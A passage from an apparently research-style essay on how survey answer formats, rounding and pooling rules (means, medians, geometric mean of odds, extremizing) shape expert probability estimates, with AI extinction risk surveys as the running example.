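Researchers noticed the second meaning because surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, produced a small peak of answers at 50%, where it made little sense. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, compared open questions, in which people supply their own number, with a scale that listed the possible answers. The peak disappeared on the scale. People who believed in an even chance could have chosen 50% there too, so Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that the open question had led some respondents to write 50 as a figure of speech. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck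 and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, later treated the surplus of 50s as a problem for anyone who bases decisions on such surveys, and looked for a way to redistribute it among the other answers.

Researchers can also ask people what they meant by their answers. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. The researchers expected people who answered 50% to say they did not know more often than people who gave other answers, especially if they had little education or found numbers difficult. The follow-up question lets an analyst distinguish a 50% meant as an estimate from one that means "I don't know", without changing the original question. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*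 (2018), which used a representative Dutch sample, Bruine de Bruin and Carman still described the excess of 50s only as "perhaps" an expression of not knowing.

Their hedge is reasonable, because not everyone in the surplus at 50% necessarily has no idea of the probability. In the HRS question about living to 75, 21.9% of people answered 50, while 12.0% answered 30, 40, 60 or 70, an average of 3% each. If people used 50 only as often as those other multiples of 10, about 3% would have chosen it, so about 19 percentage points need another explanation. Some of these people may have had no idea, and others may have rounded coarsely, since a person who uses only 0, 50 and 100 will answer 50 for anything between 25 and 75. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, measured the extent of rounding differently, using questions in a special format, and found that most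 of the 50s were grossly rounded, which is compatible with both explanations.

An answer of 50% from someone who rounds coarsely means a belief between 25% and 75%, which rules out a belief of 5%, but the same answer from someone with no idea doesn't rule out any probability.

The second person's 50% depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. If 50% is the right answer to a yes-or-no question about which one knows nothing, then a respondent with no idea should give 20% to each of the five long-run outcomes in AI Impacts' question. She would put the worst outcome at 20% on one page of the questionnaire and could put a very similar event at 50% on another, although she knew equally little about both. Her 50% would reflect the layout of the question as much as any view about AI, but it would still enter the mean as a full 50%.

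### Whether finer answers carry information

Rounding matters only if the lost digits carried information. Foreign-policy analysts have argued about this for decades, partly because of cases like the Bay of Pigs. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but their written report to President Kennedy said it had "a fair chance". The report's writer expected this to be read as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. Defenders of vague wording reply that world politics is too complicated for anyone to tell a 60% chance from a 70% one, so a number would only make a gut feeling look rigorous.

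Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, examined rounding in the records of the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The records contained 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The forecasters typed percentages and could be as precise as they liked. Of their forecasts, 49% were multiples of 10 and another 25% were odd multiples of 5. The other 26% were not multiples of 5, a far larger share than for any question in the HRS.

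To measure accuracy, Friedman and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. (Some papers add the squared errors for the event and for its opposite, which doubles every score.) Over many forecasts, people get better average scores by giving high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that don't.

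They then made the forecasts less precise by dividing the scale into bins and moving each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much worse the average score became on each question. With three equal bins, everything from 67% to 100% becomes 83.3%. They tried two bins, roughly like saying only that something is likely or unlikely; three, for low, moderate and high confidence; and seven, for the verbal scales that US intelligence agencies use. One of the two seven-bin scales has equal bins. The other, which the Director of National Intelligence introduced in 2015, has narrow bins at the ends, the lowest running from 1% to 5%.

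The first row of the table gives each group's average Brier score before rounding. The other rows give the average increase after rounding, with the median across questions in brackets.

| | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before rounding | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Two bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
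| Three bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Seven bins, narrow at the ends | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Coarse bins most hurt the superforecasters, the top 2% of performers in each year, because they had the most accuracy to lose. The percentage losses are enormous partly because they are measured relative to very small scores. If a forecaster gives 2% to something that doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. Moving the forecast to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bins, raises the score nearly thirteenfold, to 0.0051. The medians are the better guide because they are less sensitive to such cases.

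For untrained forecasters, percentages rounded into seven bins were almost as good as the originals. Reducing the answers to "likely" or "unlikely" lost useful information, even for this group.

Friedman and colleagues' results for forecasts between 0% and 14% bear most directly on AI risk, because ESPAI's two latest medians for extinction or disempowerment, 5% and 10%, both fall in that range. When the researchers replaced every forecast in the range with its midpoint, about 7%, superforecasters' scores became 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median, so their distinctions between 1%, 5% and 10% were informative. For the forecasters as a whole, scores became 3.4% worse on average but improved by 0.5% at the median question, presumably because many forecasters had been overconfident and moving their forecasts towards 7% corrected that. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes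 confident mistakes more heavily, the improvement at the median was 7.5%.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal bins each forecaster could use before further precision stopped making a detectable difference. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide, which is coarser than the 5-point steps that forecasters generally favoured. The test was conservative, since it can miss small gains, and equal bins fit poorly at the ends of the scale, where precision helped superforecasters most.

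People who forecast more accurately and answered more questions could usefully divide the probability scale into more bins. So could those whom the organisers had randomly assigned to an hour of training or to a team. Once accuracy was taken into account, education, numeracy and the share of a person's forecasts that were not multiples of 10 made no clear difference. Among forecasters of similar skill and experience, habitually writing 7% or 43% rather than 10% or 40% was no sign that someone could draw finer distinctions.

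A little algebra explains why such small differences are hard to detect. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is unavoidable because even a perfect forecaster can't know how an uncertain event will turn out. The second is the penalty for giving a probability that differs from the true one. Suppose the true probability is 7% and a forecaster rounds it to 5%. The first term is 0.0651, and the penalty adds 0.0004, or 0.6%. On any one question, luck affects the score much more than that. It would take about 2,600 independent questions, each with a true probability of 7%, before the expected advantage of saying 7% instead of 5% was twice its standard error. The tournament had 380 questions, with probabilities of every size.

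There are no such questions about extinction. The tournament's forecasts came an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data cannot describe forecasts over several years. Precision helped at both shorter and longer horizons in the tournament, but even the longest was a matter of months. The forecasters could also revise their numbers as news came in, and they found out how earlier questions had ended. An AI researcher who puts the risk of human extinction over the next century at 7% has had no comparable chance to learn whether her 7% events happen more often than her 5% ones. She may have good reasons for choosing 7% over 5% or 10%, but the tournament gives other people no grounds for reading her answer as more precise than "5% to 10%".

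## Small probabilities and the format of the answer

An AI researcher who thinks an event has a 7% probability and writes 5% understates her belief by less than a third. But if she thinks the probability is 1 in 10,000 and the survey asks for a whole percentage, she can write either 0%, which means that the event is impossible, or 1%, which overstates her belief a hundredfold.

### The bottom of the percentage scale

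The lower the belief, the worse the choice becomes:

| Belief | As a percentage | Overstatement if she writes 1% | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 2 times | −5.29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 times | −6.91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 100 times | −9.21 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 10,000 times | −13.82 |

In log odds, 1% is about 4.6 units from both 50% and 1 in 10,000. A scale of whole percentages has 48 values between 1% and 50% but none between 0% and 1%.

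Many answer boxes accept decimals, so an expert could write 0.01%, but few people do this unprompted because the familiar low answers are 0, 1, 5 and 10. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting numbers to the public, suggests that frequencies such as "1 in 10,000" may work better than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

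A 0% is about as hard to interpret as a 50%. One respondent may think the event is impossible, while another thinks it too unlikely to bother with. A 1% has a similar problem, because it is the smallest whole number available to someone who doesn't want to rule the event out. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) cites an earlier US survey about human extinction from AI by 2100, in which the most common answer was about 1%. Some of those people may have meant 1 in 100 and others "as low as I can go". But the median in that survey was about 15%, so about half of the respondents gave answers well above the bottom of the scale.

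Some people seem to use a percentage mainly to express an attitude. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives an example in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). By his account, a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She replied that she had to be an optimist, then put the chance at about 15%. She could presumably have expressed the same optimism with 1% or 0.01%.

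People can underestimate or overestimate very small probabilities. According to Morris, who set out the institute's research plans with its staff, people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, as a survey about extinction does.

### The same people, asked twice

The Forecasting Research Institute found out how much the format can matter when it ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). For comparison, the institute put similar questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

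When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he at first thought the institute might as well have asked random people on the internet.

The institute then gave the same group a different questionnaire, which first showed them ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then estimated the risk in question by filling in the X in "1 in X".

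| Median answer | Percentage | "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

These are medians, so a few eccentric answers can't explain the drop. At least half of the answers to the general question were 1 in 15 million or lower. Taken literally, that means humanity is less likely to end this century than a particular baby is to grow up to be president. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government weighing the cost of a safety measure against its benefits could reach opposite decisions depending on which questionnaire it used.

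The log-odds formula for distorted probabilities makes it hard to believe that the participants held one belief throughout and merely expressed it differently. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier and 50% as the fixed point, a belief of 1 in 15 million would be reported as roughly 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of 5%. Reporting it as 5% would require a slope of about 0.18, which would also turn a belief of 1% into 30%. More likely, many participants had no definite probability in mind and worked one out from whatever the questionnaire gave them.

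The answers do agree on one thing. On the percentage questionnaire, the median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes, and on the other it was 50%. The format moved both figures enormously but barely changed the relation between them. (Medians need not divide up neatly in this way, so the agreement is only suggestive.)

### What moved the answers

The follow-up changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it can't tell us how much each contributed. Separating them would take at least two more groups, one giving percentages after seeing the examples and one filling in "1 in X" without them. Neither appears in the published comparison:

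| | Percentage | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5% | Missing |
| Examples, some very rare | Missing | 1 in 15 million |

Readers argued about this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that introduced the tournament report. One took the result as strong evidence that people anchor in both directions, towards the range from 1 to 99 when they answer in percentages and far below it when they see examples of rare events. Another expected the examples to matter more than the switch from percentages. The first reader replied that even with few examples, the formats have their own associations, because people see percentages in election forecasts, where most numbers lie between 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" in lotteries. Someone who wants to express "possible, but extremely unlikely" would therefore choose very different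 numbers in the two formats.

That explanation is plausible, and the readers also proposed a way to test it. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003% and the presidency at 0.00001%. The other would answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a death in a car accident (1 in 100). If the first group still gave tiny answers and the second did not, the examples would be the cause.

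The institute has tried something close to half of this. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute surveyed the public again with a new list that left out the rarest events, and that several people chose the lowest number on it. The examples largely determined these people's answers. Karger suggests that they may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or that they may be trying to say that they think the risk is very low. In the second case, their "1 in X" ranks the risk as no likelier than anything on the list and has little meaning as a number. The same could be true of people who choose 1% on a percentage scale.

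Asking people the same question twice may also have affected their answers. A participant who had just answered 5%, then saw a list of rare events and the same question again, could reasonably infer that the researchers thought 5% was too high. Giving the second questionnaire to different people would have avoided this.

The "1 in X" format can also confuse people because X gets larger as the risk gets smaller. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns that readers may take 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500. A respondent who made this mistake would type a large X to express great concern, and the analyst would record a tiny probability. But the coin and lightning examples should have made the direction clear to most people, and confusion seems unlikely to account for much of a 750,000-fold drop.

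These doubts don't make the 5% reliable, because a change in the questionnaire was enough to replace people's first answer with one several hundred thousand times smaller, whether the examples, the format or the repetition moved them. The 1 in 15 million is no better evidence of what they really believed, since a different list would probably have produced a different number. Karger thinks people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that comparisons might help them. In the interview he concludes that the format is another source of uncertainty, which anyone using such forecasts in a model should add to the rest.

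### Whether experts would move as far

A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting in a personal capacity in a discussion of the institute's announcement, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member expected the tournament's participants to be less susceptible, because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and formed views, so the question would influence their answers less, and because superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than educated members of the public.

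Superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, so the percentage scale did not prevent them from giving answers below 1%.

The argument about settled views has a weakness. A person with a settled view will probably give similar answers in both formats, but she may have settled on a figure that she first saw as a percentage. Karger describes experts in the tournament who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. The tournament's briefing on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. An expert who has adopted such a number could repeat it as "1 in 20" without ever having considered whether 1 in 2,000 would describe her judgement better.

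The reader who had raised the problem agreed that experts would move less than the public, but pointed out that a shift much smaller than the public's six orders of magnitude could still be large. Suppose that the new format lowered the experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 ten-thousandfold and the superforecasters' a thousandfold. The experts would go from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. Both groups would have moved much less than the public, but the best-known disagreement in the tournament would have disappeared.

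In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the second questionnaire on experts or superforecasters, but might. No published test seems to have followed. Until one does, the staff member's expectation is a reasonable guess about people who spent months on these questions. It applies less well to the thousands of AI researchers who answer an emailed survey, many of whom may never have estimated the probability of extinction before.

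### Older experiments with rare risks

Psychologists knew long before the tournament that the wording of a question can change people's estimates of rare harms. In 1983 Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked members of the public how deadly various diseases and accidents were, using four mathematically equivalent versions of the question. One version might ask how many of every 100,000 people with a disease die of it, and another how many survive for each one who dies. If 50 in 100,000 die, then 1,999 survive for each death, so either answer can be converted into the other. After conversion, the estimated death rates still differed greatly between versions, but the order in which people ranked the dangers was much more stable.

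The institute's two questionnaires show a similar pattern, with AI accounting for about half of the total risk on both. Comparisons between risks estimated in the same format may therefore be more reliable than the estimate for any single risk. But Fischhoff and MacGregor could check their participants' estimates against death statistics, whereas nobody has a correct figure for extinction.

Another approach is to give people more room at the bottom of the scale. Marking a position on a line reduced the number of round answers in Honda and colleagues' experiments, but an ordinary line is too coarse for rare events. On a 10-centimetre line, 1% is one millimetre from the end and 1 in 10,000 is a hundredth of a millimetre. In 2000, Steven Woloshin and colleagues proposed a scale with a magnifying glass that enlarges the part below 1%. If the enlarged strip gave each tenfold drop two centimetres,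 it could run from 1% to 1 in a million in eight centimetres. People could then mark very low probabilities without typing any zeros. But the extra space, like a list of rare events, may lead respondents to think that sensible answers lie below 1%.

Specialists also have trouble with these formats. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get thousands of probabilities from doctors for a computer model of oesophageal cancer. The researchers first gave them a line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1. The doctors were uncomfortable with so little to go by, and when they marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks to look good. Frequencies were no easier, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and the doctors found it hard, if not impossible, to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics. The researchers also tried lotteries,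 in which an expert compares a bet on the event with a bet at known odds, but the situations were often hard to imagine and the method took too long.

If cancer specialists cannot picture a hundred patients, someone who answers "1 in 15 million" can hardly be picturing 15 million cases. Experiments also haven't shown that frequencies are generally easier to understand than probabilities. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) notes that earlier research favoured frequencies, but Joslyn and Nichols found in 2009 that people understood a forecast better as a probability. Those studies tested people reading forecasts, and making a forecast may be difficult in different ways.

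### Testing formats where the answer is known

Ordinary forecasting questions help little with very small probabilities. A researcher would need about 30,000 independent questions about events with a probability of 1 in 10,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of those events happen.

Questions about causes of death avoid this problem because official statistics cover millions of people. Researchers can ask for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, vary the format of the question and see which format produces answers closest to the recorded rate. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether this would hold up. He also did not know whether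 people answer such questions more accurately by thinking hard or by giving the first number that occurs to them.

Morris proposes two further tests. The institute could check whether a good forecaster's tiny probabilities contradict one another. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 1 in a million and extinction from all causes at 1 in 10 million has made a mistake, whatever the real risks are. Researchers could also build simulated worlds in which they know the correct probabilities. Morris also suggests asking whether a risk is greater or smaller than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, instead of asking for a number.

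The practical question behind this work is whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Morris reports that if they cannot, some advocates of the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when the dangers of a technology are uncertain, would treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. A reader of the plan replied that forecasters probably err mostly in one direction. People rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001%, so they are more likely to write 0.001% for such an event than to make the opposite mistake. That seems right for people who have only a blank box for their answer, but the institute's second questionnaire may have pushed them in the other direction.

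If a format helped people estimate the risk of death from bee stings, that would be useful but limited evidence that it would help them estimate the risk of extinction by AI. People have heard of deaths from stings and can compare them with deaths from other causes. For extinction by AI, they would have to choose the comparisons themselves, and much of the disagreement about the risk is about which comparisons are apt.

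## Rules for pooling probabilities

If five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 7%, every reasonable way of combining their answers gives a figure close to 5%. But if they answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the group's figure can be 13%, 5%, 3.5% or well below 1%, depending on the rule. The answers to ESPAI's extinction question are at least this spread out.

### Five rules and one set of answers

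In the table, n is the number of people and p₁ to pₙ are their answers.

| Rule | How to calculate it | Result for the five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 13.2% |
| Median | Take the middle answer in order of size | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the k lowest and k highest answers and take the mean of the rest | 5.3% (k = 1) |
| Geometric mean of odds | Average the log odds and convert the result back to a probability | 3.5% |
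| Extremized geometric mean of odds | Multiply the average log odds by a factor above 1 before converting back | 0.13% (factor of 2) |

The log odds of the five answers are −6.91, −4.60, −2.94, −2.20 and 0. Their average is −3.33, which corresponds to a geometric mean of odds of 0.0358 and a probability of 0.0358/1.0358, or 3.5%. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives the same odds, hence the name. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves is a mistake, because the results for an event happening and not happening may not add up to 100%. If one expert says 99% and another says 1%, both results are 9.9%, whereas pooling the odds gives 50% for each.

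The rules differ most in how they respond when one person changes her answer:

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer becomes 1 in a million | Highest answer becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

Of the five experts, the one who says 50% contributes 10 of the 13.2 percentage points in the mean. The one who says 0.1% contributes almost nothing and would barely lower the mean by giving an even smaller probability. With the geometric mean of odds, each tenfold drop in one expert's odds divides the group's odds by about 1.6.

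The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. This protects it from typing errors and wild guesses, but it also ignores how far apart the answers are. If three experts say 5% and two say 99%, the median is 5%. If one of the three changes her answer to 99%, the median jumps to 99%.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median that drops equal numbers of answers from both ends. When the answers are skewed, the two ends affect the result very unequally. Dropping only the 0.1% would raise the mean of the other four answers to 16.5%, whereas dropping only the 50% would lower it to 4.0%. Nearly all of the fall from the mean of 13.2% to the trimmed mean of 5.3% therefore comes from removing the most worried person's answer.

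When answers are pooled by the geometric mean of odds, a single 0% makes the pooled figure 0%, whatever everyone else says, because the log odds of 0% are minus infinity. Analysts usually replace zeros with a small positive number, but there is no way to tell from the data which number to use, since a 0% can mean different things to different people. If a tenth of the respondents answer 0%, replacing their answers with 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000 halves the group's odds.

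### When the mean is exactly right

Suppose that 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% of the balls in five urns are red. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it, the chance that the ball is red is 13.2%, the mean of the five percentages. The same reasoning applies to experts if exactly one of them has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that one. A person who believes this should adopt the mean of the experts' probabilities as her own.

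The mean also respects marginalization. This property concerns questions with several possible outcomes, some of which belong together. A rule has it if adding up outcomes before pooling gives the same result as pooling first and adding up afterwards. Suppose two experts consider the causes of human extinction:

| | AI | Another cause | No extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 9% | 90% |
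| Second expert | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Mean | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Geometric pooling | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

Suppose two experts each give extinction a 10% chance, but one splits it 9% and 1% between two causes and the other splits it 1% and 9%. Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean for each outcome (3% for each cause and 90% for survival) and scales the results up to total 100%. This puts the chance of extinction at about 6%, lower than either expert's estimate, whereas the arithmetic mean is 10%. If the analyst had asked only whether humanity would go extinct, geometric pooling would also have given 10%. Its result depends on how finely the question divides the possibilities, which is awkward for surveys that ask about total risk in one place and its causes in another.

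### Pooling before or after new evidence

The strongest theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it is externally Bayesian. Suppose the experts all agree that a new piece of evidence is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each of them multiplies her odds by four. An externally Bayesian rule gives the same result whether the experts update before the analyst pools their answers, or the analyst pools their old answers and then updates the pooled figure.

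| Rule | Experts update, then the analyst pools | The analyst pools, then updates |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Mean of probabilities | 26.5% | 37.9% |

With the geometric mean of odds, the group behaves like one consistent person who learns from evidence. The mean seems to fail badly, since the result depends on when the analyst happens to do the sum. (For a yes-or-no question and an odd number of people, the median passes the test as well, because the same person stays in the middle.)

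But defenders of the mean can reply that the experts shouldn't keep equal weights after the evidence arrives. The expert who said 50% expected such evidence more than the others did, so its arrival is a reason to trust her more. In the urn example, Bayes' rule raises her weight from 20% to about 36%. Averaging the experts' updated answers with the new weights gives 37.9%, exactly the same as averaging first and then updating. On this view, the unweighted geometric mean is flawed because it stays consistent only by ignoring what the evidence reveals about the experts.

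### The dispute between Sevilla and Ord

In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, later director of the research organisation Epoch AI, proposed the geometric mean of odds as the default rule for combining forecasts. He cited external Bayesianity and some evidence of better accuracy. He also argued that the mean discards information from confident forecasters. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10% and an insider with privileged information puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 5%, and it would be about the same if the insider had said 1 in 10,000. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% with the insider's first answer and 0.33% with the second.

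Sevilla acknowledged that the choice often matters little. In his simulations of groups of ten forecasters, the two averages typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points when most answers were between 10% and 90%. When the answers ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%, the gap could reach 18 points.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* takes the opposite view, starting with the example of someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. Averaging the log odds gives her about 3.2%, and averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. If she has no idea which expert to trust, the urn argument supports 5.5%.

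The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book some of the experts in the XPT relied on, objected that the geometric mean could lead to bad decisions. In one of his examples, a person can take something worth 10 for certain or gamble on something worth 500. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of success, and the other gives it 0.1%. With the arithmetic mean of 5.05%, the gamble is worth about 25, so she should take it. With the geometric mean of about 1%, it is worth about 5, so she should refuse.

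Suppose the pessimistic expert says 1 in a billion instead. The mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean falls so far that the gamble would be a bad choice even if the prize were a thousand times larger. If he says zero, the geometric mean is also zero, and no prize could make the gamble worthwhile. Ord thought this was plainly wrong when one of the two experts still gives a 10% chance.

Participants in the discussion replied that a competent forecaster wouldn't say 1 in a billion without overwhelming evidence, so she deserves that much influence. Ord answered that scientists often build a model, calculate a probability of 1 in a trillion and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. If the most optimistic of the five experts did this, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 3.5% to 0.06%.

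Ord did not claim that the mean is always right. In one of his examples, one expert puts the annual chance that an institution fails at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The mean of the two probabilities implies an expected lifetime of about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies about 100. But if one of the experts is right, and each is equally likely to be, the expected lifetime is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, or 505 years. None of the usual rules produces an annual probability that implies this answer. It is better to calculate the quantity of interest under each expert's view and average the results.

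His third example shows that no formula can work from the numbers alone. A dealer gives one card each to players A, B and C from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and say that C has a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have said 0% if they held the king, so C must have it and is certain to win, but every average of 50% and 50% is 50%.

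Sevilla accepted much of this. He agreed that the mean is right when experts start from mutually exclusive assumptions. He still favoured the geometric mean of odds when each expert has already weighed all the arguments, though with less confidence than before.

It is hard to say which description fits AI researchers, but the urn argument seems closer. They have access to much of the same published work, and some have presumably considered the opposing arguments, yet someone who says 0.1% and someone who says 50% probably disagree about which arguments are sound. Averaging their log odds doesn't resolve that disagreement. The urn argument, however, requires the further assumption that each of them is equally likely to be right.

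The two averages also correspond to two ways of scoring forecasts. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and an analyst reports one of their figures at random. Her expected Brier score is 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. If she reports the mean, 30%, she scores 0.49 or 0.09, which is 0.04 lower, and so better, in both cases. No other figure guarantees her as large an improvement.

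The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this score, the geometric mean of odds, 25%, has the largest guaranteed improvement. When the event happens, the log score penalizes a forecast of 0.01% heavily and a forecast of 1% less heavily, while the Brier score penalizes the two almost equally. This gives people some reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds if they care about the difference between 0.01% and 1%, and less reason if they treat both as practically zero.

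### Extremizing

Forecasters often find that a group's average becomes more accurate if they push it away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%. This is extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where p is the pooled probability and a is the extremizing factor. The formula multiplies the log odds by a. With a factor of 2, 30% becomes 16%, 10% becomes 1.2%, and 50% stays where it is.

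Their first reason for extremizing is that the ends of the probability scale produce a skew, which pulls the mean towards 50% even if equal numbers of people err in each direction. This does not happen to the median or, arguably, to the average of the log odds.

The second reason affects all three rules. A careful forecaster knows that she lacks some of the available information, so she moves her answer towards 50%. If her own evidence points to 2% and she halves her log odds to allow for what she may have missed, she will answer 12.5%. This is sensible for one person, but a group whose members are missing different information may together have most of it. If they have all halved their log odds in this way, doubling the pooled log odds restores the 2%.

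The right extremizing factor depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If five people say 60% because they have all read the same newspaper article, the group has no more evidence than one of them, and its answer should stay at 60%. If each has a separate piece of evidence and nothing else favours either outcome, their odds of 1.5 to 1 multiply to 7.6 to 1, and the group should say 88%. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives each expert's log odds a weight of one when the experts' information is independent in this way, so the analyst adds the log odds instead of averaging them. This is the same as averaging them and extremizing by the number of experts. For the five catastrophe answers, it would give a probability of about 1 in 17 million.

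AI researchers are certainly not independent in that sense. Many have read the same papers, and some may repeat the same well-known estimates. A group of 1,500 people who share most of their information might need hardly any extremizing. The extremizing factor can't be estimated from data on extinction, because there are none, and a small change in the factor has a large effect. Extremizing the geometric mean of odds by a factor of 1.5 turns 3.5% into 0.67%, and a factor of 2.5 turns it into 0.02%.

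The formula also assumes that uncertain people move towards 50%. That may be reasonable for an election with two candidates, but an expert who feels ignorant about extinction might move towards a much lower starting point. An analyst can extremize away from a different starting point by multiplying the pooled estimate's distance from it in log odds. With a starting point of 5% and a factor of 2, the pooled 3.5% becomes 2.4% instead of 0.13%. Nobody knows what starting point AI researchers have in mind, if they have one.

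### Tests of accuracy

Researchers can compare the rules on questions whose answers later become known. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts. Their rule has one adjustable number and outperformed several common alternatives. In Sevilla's summary of the results, the extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, and the ordinary version beat the mean and the median. The best extremizing factor lay somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.9.

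Baron and colleagues analysed the first year of the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting team whose records Friedman and colleagues used to study rounding. For each of 80 questions with two possible outcomes, they split the forecasters into more and less expert halves by self-rated expertise. They then searched for the factor that gave each half the best average Brier score.

| Group and rule | Best factor | Brier score before extremizing | Brier score after extremizing |
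|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

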